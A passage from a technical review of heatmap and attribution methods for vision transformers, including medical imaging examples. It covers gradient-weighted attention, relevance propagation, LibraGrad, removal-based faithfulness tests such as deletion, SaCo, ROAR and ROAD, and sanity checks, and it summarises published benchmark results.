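| CP-LRP | 2.53 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 |
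| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

The γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions in the ordinary learned layers. Adding it to CP-LRP raised the score by 3.53, while the new attention rules added only another 0.13. The attention rules made a larger difference in a language model predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, where AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP scored 7.85. Developers must adjust the γ-rule's strength for each vision transformer, a step Achtibat and colleagues call crucial.

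AttnLRP and attention rollout also need a class token that attends to every patch. Nishankar and colleagues could apply them to only one of the seven transformer designs in their benchmark, ViT-B/16.

### What discarding negative values loses

Transformer-MM sets negative values, such as the background's −0.3, to zero. On the finished map, a region that lowers the disease score looks the same as one that has no effect, so a doctor can't see the evidence against a diagnosis.

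In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) asked why almost everyone discards the negative gradients. They ran Transformer-MM with only the positive gradients, with all the gradients, and with the gradients' absolute values. The absolute values gave nearly the same map for every class. The full gradients worked well on photographs with two kinds of object, marking the chosen one as positive and the other as negative, but they gave poor maps on photographs with a single object. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 classes depend on the same region in single-object photographs, so there is no other object for the negative values to mark.

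Arithmetic may also be part of the reason. Suppose the class token's attention weight on patch A is 0.5 in layer 2, patch A's weight on patch B is 0.4 in layer 1, and B's content lowers the class score by 2 per unit. The contribution along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 × (−2) = −0.4. The gradient at each weight already includes the effect of the other weight, so gradient times attention is −0.4 in both layers. Multiplying the layers together gives +0.16, which makes patch B appear to support the class. Clipping the negative values first gives zero, which is closer to the correct value of −0.4.

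As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose explaining the difference between two class scores instead of one score. In the X-ray example, "disease" minus "healthy" gives 1.0 for the lesion, −0.15 for the marker and −0.75 for the background. The marker raises both scores, but it raises "healthy" more, so it counts slightly against the disease.

Cui and colleagues used this kind of map to find an error in ImageNet. The network had classified a photograph labeled "kite" as a bald eagle. When they compared the two classes, the map showed the bird's white head, the best-known feature of a bald eagle, as evidence for "kite". They checked the training images labeled "kite" and found many bald eagles.

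Their numerical test is less convincing. They joined each of 5,000 images to a picture of a zebra and removed patches in order of their scores. Full gradients did about as well as positive ones when the highest scores went first, and clearly better when the lowest went first. But the zebra puts a rival object in every image, and full gradients do well on such images. In a chest X-ray, the evidence for two diagnoses may lie in the same part of the lung.

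BiCAM avoids the double negative by adding the layers instead of multiplying them. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, give patch *j* in each layer the value

$$M_j = \sum_h \alpha_{hj} \Big( v_{hj} \cdot \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial o_h} \Big)$$

where *α* is the class token's attention, *v* the value vector and *o* the class token's output from head *h*. The bracket equals the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weight, so this is gradient times attention with the sign kept. Su and Luo also divide the scores entering the softmax by a "temperature" of 2, which evens out the weights. In the X-ray example, the attention would change from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.32. The map is smoother, but it no longer uses the weights that the network used.

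They tested these settings on a ViT-B/16 with photographs from the VOC 2012 collection:

| Layers added | Temperature | Overlap with objects | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 8 | 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 4 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 8 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| Last 8 | 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

Su and Luo chose the last eight layers and a temperature of 2, which gave the best overlap. Using all 12 layers or a temperature of 3 scored better on their measure of faithfulness, so a developer who wants to know what drives the model should probably use one of those settings instead. All of these versions keep the negative values, so the ablation can't show how much keeping them contributes.

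### Choosing layers and heads

*FocusViT* (2026) multiplies attention by class-specific gradients, weights each head separately, and skips layers that do not make the map more faithful on a set of validation images. Choosing layers this way is more principled than fixing their number in advance, but it uses the measure of success to build the map. A fair comparison with other maps therefore needs new images and preferably a different test of faithfulness.

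GradSkip, by Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, adjusts the balance between attention and the residual connection. Attention rollout gives each of them half in every layer. GradSkip estimates the share *β* for each image and layer from the size of the activations multiplied by their gradients, and passes relevance down with

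$$R_{l-1} = \beta_l\, W_l^{\top} R_l + (1 - \beta_l)\, R_l$$

Here *W* is an attention table that combines the heads. Half of each head's weight depends on the gradients at the tokens it attends to, and half on how concentrated its attention is.

On ImageNet, this equal mix gave a combined insertion and deletion score of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for gradients alone and 0.33 for concentration alone. GradSkip also ignores heads whose gradient measure is below a quarter of the layer's highest, and without this filter the score was 0.37. The best settings gave exactly the scores that Buratti and colleagues report in their main comparison, so they may have tuned the method on the images they tested it on. However, GradSkip also scored highest or joint highest when applied to ViT-Base on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, so overfitting to ImageNet is a less likely explanation for its results.

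These ablations concern the heads, so they don't show whether the flexible residual share helps. GradSkip also uses the size of the gradients but not their sign, so its maps can't show evidence against a class. Cui and colleagues got nearly identical maps from absolute gradients, which is a reason to check whether GradSkip's maps are class-specific.

### Balancing the gradients

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) argues that all these methods depend on gradients that transformers distort. In a network made only of linear steps and simple on-off activations, input times gradient accounts for the whole output once the learned constants are included. Multiplication inflates the total. At *x* = 3, the function *x* · *x* is 9, but its gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18. Division has the opposite effect. The function 2*x*/*x* is always 2, so its gradient is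 0 and the input gets no credit.

In transformers, attention multiplies weights by values computed from the same tokens, and normalization divides each token by the spread of its own values. Doubling a token barely changes its normalized version, so input times gradient across the normalization step is close to zero.

LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the prediction stays the same. It treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization and the gate in each activation function as constants. Mehri and colleagues compared methods with and without this change on a ViT-B, removing the highest-scoring patches first. Higher numbers mean that accuracy fell faster. MURA is a collection of bone X-rays.

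| Method | ImageNet | With LibraGrad | MURA | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 58.2 | 61.6 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 | 22.2 | 30.1 |
| Input × gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 | 32.8 | 43.2 |

Input times gradient got worse on the bone X-rays and Transformer-MM hardly changed there, although Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. Of these four methods, FullGrad+ gained the most. It adds up input times gradient over every layer and includes the learned constants. With LibraGrad, it beat Transformer-MM on both collections without multiplying anything by an attention map. Mehri and colleagues conclude that special combinations of attention and gradients are unnecessary once the gradients are balanced. On this evidence, attention weights may help mainly by compensating for poor gradients.

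In the masking example, LibraGrad would not account for the marker drawing attention away from the lesion, because it treats attention weights as constants. It still does well on deletion tests, and AttnLRP gained only 0.13 from its attention rules. Redirected attention may therefore matter less in a full vision transformer than in a classifier with three regions, although it could still determine the sign of the attribution for a patch that receives a large share of the attention and contributes little.

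### Adding learned features

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Sula, 2026) modifies Transformer-MM with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature might respond to the edge of a rib and another to a tube. For each patch, feature-gradient attribution combines the strength of each active feature with the gradient of the class score in that feature's direction. The result scales the patch's gradient-weighted attention up or down before Transformer-MM accumulates it across layers.

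Sula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural images, using two vision transformers. Compared with Transformer-MM, the method improved two faithfulness measures, SaCo by 10.5 to 34.8 percent and faithfulness correlation by 9.7 to 43.0 percent. It also improved results on a pixel-removal test by 1.8 to 10.8 percent. No measure got worse on any of the three datasets.

The dictionary may not be responsible for all of the gain. If the autoencoder reproduces the token accurately and the software adds up the feature scores, the total is close to input times gradient for that token, which can be computed without an autoencoder. Scaling Transformer-MM by plain input times gradient would show how much the features contribute. Even if they contribute little, they could still be useful, because a developer could look up which feature made a patch bright and see whether it responds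 to lung tissue or to lettering.

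## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Most of the faithfulness scores quoted so far come from tests that remove part of an image and measure how the prediction changes. If the map correctly indicates how much a region matters, removing that region should change the class score by a corresponding amount. These tests don't need a radiologist's outline, but it is hard to remove part of an image without introducing something else in its place.

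### Deletion and insertion

The usual form of the two most common tests comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). A deletion test on the X-ray classifier starts with the whole image and the predicted probability of, say, pneumonia. The software ranks the 196 patches by their values on the map and removes them a few at a time, highest first, running the classifier again after each removal. It then plots the probability against the fraction of patches removed and calculates the area under the curve.

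Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the patches is removed. The area under the curve is 0.30. With a worse map, the probability might fall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, giving an area of 0.55. A lower area is better because a good map ranks the influential patches first. An insertion test instead starts with an empty image and restores the patches, highest values first, so a higher area is better.

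The deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results for the same map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the early steps of a deletion test stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black image. Sharp maps therefore tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because secondary evidence helps to build a recognizable image. The paper recommends deletion, though the method it proposes also does best on that test.

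Both tests use only how the patches rank. A map that gives a lesion a score of 0.9 and the next patch 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, although the two maps would look very different to a doctor.

### Removing one group at a time

Deletion also mixes up the effects of different regions. When the software removes the lowest-ranked tenth of the image, the other nine tenths are already gone, so the test can't show the effect of removing that tenth alone. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, to avoid this.

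The software sorts the pixels by their map values, divides them into *K* groups of equal size, and adds up the values in each group to get its salience *s*. It replaces one group with the image's average colour, records the drop in the model's confidence, and restores the group before moving to the next. Then it compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher salience caused at least as large a drop, the difference in salience counts in the map's favour. If not, the same difference counts against it:

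$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

Here the groups run from highest salience to lowest, and σ is 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 for a pair in the wrong order. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1.

Take three groups with salience 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whose removal lowers the confidence by 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05.

| Pair | Difference in salience | Confidence drops | Counts as |
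|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.3 | 0.20 and 0.25 | −0.3 |
| First and third | 0.5 | 0.20 and 0.05 | +0.5 |
| Second and third | 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.05 | +0.2 |

One pair violates the order, so the coefficient is (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3)/1.0 = 0.4.

SaCo penalizes a misordered pair of groups more when the map gives them very different salience than when their salience is nearly equal, which deletion can't do. But the formula doesn't include the size of the confidence drops. If the second group had lowered the confidence by 0.90 instead of 0.25, the coefficient would still be 0.4. The coefficient also depends on how the map scales its values. If each group were a single patch, squaring the map would keep the order but change the salience to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and the coefficient would fall to 0.23.

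The number of groups, *K*, also affects the SaCo score. In Wu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, Transformer-MM scored 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty. ATTCAT, another method that combines attention with gradients, scored far below Transformer Attribution with five groups (0.32 against 0.57) but above it with twenty (0.36 against 0.29). A SaCo score therefore means little unless the researchers state *K*.

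Removing groups one at a time can miss redundant evidence. If pneumonia is visible in both lungs and either lung is enough for the diagnosis, removing one barely changes the model's output. SaCo would then penalize a map that correctly highlights both lungs, while a deletion test would show the output fall once both were removed.

### Scoring a random map

Removing pixels in any order eventually destroys the image, so an area of 0.30 can't be interpreted without the score for a random order. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a linnet. They removed pixels in the order given by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention, and by a map of random numbers. With all three, confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30 percent of the image was gone, and further removals hardly changed it. All three maps scored high on a standard measure based on the average drop.

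On whole data sets, the random map also scored about as well as published methods, and beat some of them, including Transformer Attribution, on four common measures. A random map scores about zero on SaCo, because the group with the higher salience causes the larger drop only about half the time.

A random map also helps show whether removing patches is enough in itself to lower the model's confidence. If confidence collapses when randomly chosen patches are removed, it would probably have collapsed whichever patches the map being tested had picked.

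### Taking a patch out of the image

Early tests removed patches by painting over them, but the added colour can itself affect the classifier's prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored to a plain background for a balloon. To reduce this effect, they started the insertion test from a blurred image. They kept a constant colour for the deletion test because a good classifier could often infer the contents of small blurred regions from their surroundings, so its confidence didn't fall. A constant colour makes the deletion curve drop faster, but the colour itself causes some of that drop.

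Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much painting over parts of an image distorts a model's predictions. They blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that resemble the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most predictions had little to do with the photograph.

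This can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested explanations from LIME, which estimates the importance of regions by switching them on and off in many combinations. They compared a network's own explanation with one from a second copy trained from a different random start, one from a different type of network, and a random explanation. On the ResNet-50, removing the top regions flipped the prediction about equally often for all four explanations.

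Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process a set of tokens and don't need a complete grid. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches. A small vision transformer then kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the old one. Its own LIME explanation now did best on the removal test, followed by the explanation from the second copy, while the other two had little effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends discarding tokens for the same reason.

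Attention masking does the same thing inside the network by setting the masked patch's score to minus infinity before the softmax in every layer. The patch's attention weight is then zero, and the remaining weights still sum to one. In a standard vision transformer, this has the same result as dropping the token, because attention is the only route from one patch to another. Swin also merges neighbouring patches between stages, so a masked patch's content can return through the merge unless the developer blocks that too.

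Removal tests such as attention masking measure only how well a map predicts the effect of removing a region, which can differ from what the region contributes to the score. In the small X-ray classifier described earlier, the text marker adds to the disease score, yet masking it raises the score. This mismatch wouldn't lower the result of a gradient-times-attention map on a deletion test, because the map still ranks the three regions correctly, but it would on a test that checks signs.

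### Retraining and realistic filling

For convolutional networks, which have no tokens to drop, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The test computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that the replaced pixels are familiar to it, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-scoring pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly.

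A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information.

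Hooker and colleagues then tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works back through the network. All three seemed to work until the model was retrained, when they did no better than random removal or a filter that marks edges without using the network. Two other methods did far better than random. One averages the squares of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

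These results are weaker evidence against gradient maps than they appear, because the retrained network is not the one the maps describe. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on the metal marker at the edge of the film, and a faithful map highlights it. ROAR removes the marker from every image, the new network learns to use the lungs, and accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and redundant information, and they test several levels of removal so that a sudden drop can reveal redundancy. That helps only if the map also ranks the substitute evidence highly. ROAR mainly measures where a data set holds information about the labels, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know which information a particular network used.

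Retraining also takes a lot of computation, with five networks to train for every method and every level of removal. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*: the shape and position of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object but leaves a hole in the same place, so a retrained network can still work out the answer. Rong and colleagues measured the effect by training a network on only the outlines of the removed areas. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

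Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each hole so that it is hard to find. It sets every missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x = \tfrac16 \sum_{\text{4 direct}} x_n + \tfrac1{12} \sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x_n$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled-in pixels by their smoothness.

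When removed pixels were filled in the ordinary way, removing the highest-scoring pixels first and removing the lowest-scoring first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. One version of integrated gradients ranked first under one removal order and last under the other. ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also largely agreed under ROAD, with correlations of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the computing time to about 1 percent of ROAR's.

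A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement. Some of it may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at ranking the important ones. On a medical image, filling in a small nodule from the neighbouring pixels would make it look something like ordinary lung, which is close to what a doctor means by removing it. Filling half a lung this way produces a smooth grey patch that doesn't occur in real patients. Attention masking avoids this problem for a standard vision transformer, and Jain and colleagues found that retraining made almost no difference once they dropped tokens.

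### Randomizing the model

Another kind of check alters the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. If a heatmap for a CT scan looked the same whether the network had been trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it could not be showing how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

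Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backprop failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. A person comparing the pictures could easily have mistaken the damaged network's map for a real explanation.

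*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later disputed how much a failure proves. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even a random network may respond to it, and the maps for the trained and random networks can match without any fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

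*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the checks to rank attribution methods. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is close to its minimum when they are unrelated, so a method that outputs pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, and noisy gradient maps benefit too. Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier on top of them can use it, and a faithful map has to leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. In networks with residual connections, some information also bypasses the randomized layers. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of one such network still correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomized.

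Guided Backprop had failed the original checks, but it clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues tested the methods by blurring parts of the image. The two kinds of test can therefore rank methods in opposite orders.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes averaging over several samples to reduce the effect of noise, and a second version of the test that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the random weights are drawn. None of these critics rejects the basic idea that a map is no use for explaining a network if it stays the same after the whole network is randomized. This holds at least when the image contains more than one thing that the map could have highlighted.

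Passing a randomization test proves much less than failing one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized the layers of a modified vision transformer and found little similarity between the old and new maps. It took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but a noisy map would have changed just as much.

The first step of the check randomizes the last linear layer, which turns the class token into class scores. This makes the diagnoses meaningless but doesn't change an ordinary attention map, because the model computes all its attention weights before that layer. The map changes only when the randomization reaches the attention layers.

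### A breast MRI classifier under four kinds of removal

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared removal methods on a medical vision transformer. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

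The classifier was a medical slice transformer, a design that Müller-Franzes and colleagues had used for breast, lung and knee scans. It processes each slice of a scan separately and combines the slices with a second transformer. Its accuracy across the three classes was only 0.57. It did best on malignant lesions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but it missed 47 percent of them. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

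Poolpol and colleagues tested seven methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use no gradients. The other five are Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR, which uses gradients to weight the heads in a rollout. They removed patches in steps of 5 percent and in four ways. Black and white filling used values 10 standard deviations below and above the mean, which are outside the range of any test image. The third fill was the lowest intensity in the scan itself, and the fourth method was attention masking. These are the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

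| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the gradient methods score between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random map scores 0.355. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that none of the methods works. With attention masking, the best two score as low as 0.336, against 0.512 for the random map, and the 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart. The difference between the tests comes mainly from the random map's score. Black patches are so unlike anything in an MRI scan that they ruin the prediction wherever they are placed, so a good map can do little better than a random one.

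In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout lead in all four columns, HiResCAM comes last among the gradient methods in all four, and the methods that change places are nearly tied. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the removal method. The removal method mainly affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. Filling with the scan's lowest intensity did this almost as well as attention masking, which makes it useful for networks where masking is difficult.

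Small differences in the study deserve little weight. GMAR's score with attention masking is 0.412 in the comparison of removal methods but about 0.445 in the main results, though both should come from the same test. That gap is larger than most of the differences among the weaker methods.

### How much of the advantage comes from the class

The deletion test tracks the model's confidence in one class. A gradient method makes its map for that class, while an attention map is the same for every class. To compare the two fairly, Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes and repeated the test with attention masking.

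| Map | For one class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | | 0.413 |

Last-layer attention (0.407) and the best averaged gradient method (0.403) score about the same. On the insertion test, the two attention maps (0.562 and 0.565) beat averaged gradient attention rollout (0.537) and roughly equal averaged HiResCAM (0.568). Much of the two leading methods' advantage therefore comes from explaining a single class. But gradients alone aren't enough, because Grad-SAM and HiResCAM do no better than plain attention even when they do this.

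For the averaged maps, Poolpol and colleagues used the absolute values of the gradients, so the maps lost their signs as well as their class. In the small X-ray classifier, averaging the absolute products for "disease" and "healthy" gives 0.5 for the lesion, 0.18 for the text marker and 0.38 for the background. A deletion test on "disease" would then remove the lesion first and the background second. With attention masking, removing the lesion lowers the disease score to −0.25, but then removing the background raises it to 0.2, because the background was evidence against the disease. The map for "disease" alone ranks the marker second, and removing the marker after the lesion lowers the score to −1. The missing signs may also explain some of the loss in the MRI study.

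The original comparison was unfair if it was meant to test whether gradients trace the flow of information through a transformer better than attention weights do, because only the gradient method is given the class. A fairer test would measure the change in all three probabilities together, so that a class-agnostic map could get credit for finding regions that matter to any of them.

A doctor who looks at a heatmap for "malignant" wants to know what raised that score. Because the class is known, a method that uses it gives a better answer, and averaging gradients over classes discards the reason for computing them. The class-specific comparison is therefore the right one for choosing a map to display beside a diagnosis. In this study, attention maps were still as good as class-averaged gradients at finding the regions a network uses, and clearly better than random, so it would be wrong to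 call them bad at that task.

### A test protocol

A developer with a trained vision transformer and a few hundred labelled scans can run a reasonable test in five steps.

1. Choose the removal method before looking at any results. Attention masking is the best default for a standard vision transformer. Where the architecture rules it out, ROAD's filling or the scan's own lowest intensity is better than black or white. Masking random patches first is a useful check, because accuracy should decline gradually.

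2. Fix the target class, and use the same one for the map and the curve. The predicted class suits a test of how the classifier reached its decisions, and the true class can give a different result whenever the classifier is wrong. At an accuracy of 0.57, that would be about 50 of the 116 test samples in the breast MRI study. If doctors will see maps for several diagnoses, the test should cover all of those, including the ones that the classifier rejects.

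3. Score random maps on the same images, averaging over several random orders, and report each method's distance from them. An edge filter is a good second control, since ribs and organ borders attract many methods whatever the network has learned.

4. Give confidence intervals. All the methods run on the same patients, so the most informative interval is for the difference between two methods on each image, which is usually narrower than the intervals for the separate averages. It should treat several scans from one patient as one unit. Even a narrow interval covers only one trained network, and training a second copy from a different random start shows how much the ranking varies.

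5. Add a second metric that can fail in a different way. Insertion is a weak choice on its own because it shares deletion's removal method and ignores the size of the values. SaCo takes the values into account, and it can use attention masking in place of the average colour. For maps with signs, the violation test of Liu and colleagues checks whether the top region really supports the prediction, which the usual removal tests can miss.

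## What comparisons have found on natural images

In faithfulness tests on photographs, gradient-weighted attention has usually scored higher than attention alone. Grad-CAM has ranked near the top in some comparisons and near the bottom in others, partly because researchers use the name for different calculations.

### The 2021 benchmark

When Chefer and colleagues introduced Transformer Attribution, they compared it with five other methods on a ViT-Base. They used the same two tests as in the ablations described earlier. One measures the area under the accuracy curve as pixels are removed from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the other measures overlap with outlines drawn by people on another 4,276 images.

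| Method | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Relevance propagation to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Relevance propagation to the last attention layer | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
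| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Transformer Attribution performed best in all three tests. It led rollout by 3.02 points in the first, but gradients explain less than half of that lead because they contributed only 1.20 points in the ablations. Chefer and colleagues did not include a random map, so the scores rank the methods but don't measure how far each one is from chance.

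Chefer and colleagues also repeated the removal tests with maps for the true class instead of the predicted one. Transformer Attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04. The gain is small partly because the two classes are the same whenever the network is right. Relevance propagation to the last attention layer scored 19.64 both times, which fits their observation that its maps hardly change with the class.

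Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) independently reran the outline test in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* and got an overlap score of 61.99 for Transformer Attribution, almost identical to the original. Rollout scored 55.42 with Chefer and colleagues' code and 59.86 with code from Hu and colleagues, which cut Transformer Attribution's lead from 6.6 points to 2.1. Kurek and colleagues attribute the difference to how the code passes relevance through linear layers. But rollout multiplies attention weights and passes no relevance through those layers, so the cause is still unclear.

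The lead over rollout disappeared on photographs with small changes designed to mislead the network. Both methods had an overlap of 0.52 on ViT-Base, and rollout was slightly ahead on DeiT-Base, a network of similar design (0.48 against 0.46). One possible reason is that such changes often alter the predicted class but not the outline the map has to match.

Hu and colleagues had ranked rollout below Grad-CAM on altered photographs. Kurek and colleagues point out that in those results, each of the five methods beats the next by exactly 0.02 on every localization measure, for three networks and three collections of images. Their own results did not show this regularity, and rollout beat Grad-CAM on the ViT-Base by 0.52 to 0.42. Hu and colleagues' ranking therefore needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

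### Separating gradients from layers

Transformer Attribution differs from a last-layer attention map in several ways at once. Wu and colleagues tested two of these differences separately, using the SaCo coefficient, which is higher when the regions a map scores highly affect the model's confidence most. These are averages over three transformers on ImageNet, with ten groups of pixels:

| | Attention alone | Attention × gradient |
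|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers combined | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Gradients added about 0.2 in both rows, while combining the layers added less than 0.1. Transformer-MM, which uses gradients and combines the layers, scored highest of the ten methods Wu and colleagues compared. As in the breast MRI study, part of the benefit of gradients probably comes from explaining the right class.

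Gradients without attention did poorly. Integrated gradients scored 0.16, slightly below last-layer attention. With twenty groups of pixels, integrated gradients scored higher, 0.18 to 0.14, so the two methods are roughly level. Transformer-MM did far better than either method in both cases.

Integrated gradients also did best on three common tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels first, and worst on one that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. Its maps score every pixel separately, so removing a tenth of the pixels leaves speckle across much of the photograph. If speckle disrupts the network, the network's confidence will fall quickly whichever pixels are removed first, which helps the method on the first three tests and hurts it on the fourth.

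Grad-CAM scored only 0.11, but that score reflects more than its use of gradients. Wu and colleagues followed Chefer and colleagues in applying Grad-CAM to the last layer's attention weights, so it uses the same weights and gradients as the version that scored 0.38. The main difference is that Grad-CAM averages each head's gradients, which in this test seems to have lowered the score more than using gradients raised it.

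The results therefore favour multiplying attention by its gradient patch by patch. They are weaker evidence that attention is necessary, because integrated gradients was the only method in the comparison that used gradients without attention weights or relevance propagation. The LibraGrad results described earlier suggest that corrected gradients can work without attention.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

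Nishankar and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in August 2026. They applied 13 methods to a ResNet-50 and seven transformers or related designs, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and always explaining the predicted class. These are some of the results for the ViT-B/16:

| Method | Brightest point in the object's box | Change under slight noise (lower is better) | Share of the map inside the object's outline |
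|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 1.110 | not tested |
| Saliency | 0.65 | 2.692 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.56 |

Rollout was the most stable method, but it found the object only slightly more often than picking a random point did. Its stability is less useful than it looks because its maps were nearly flat, and a map with the same value everywhere would never change and so would get a perfect score of zero.

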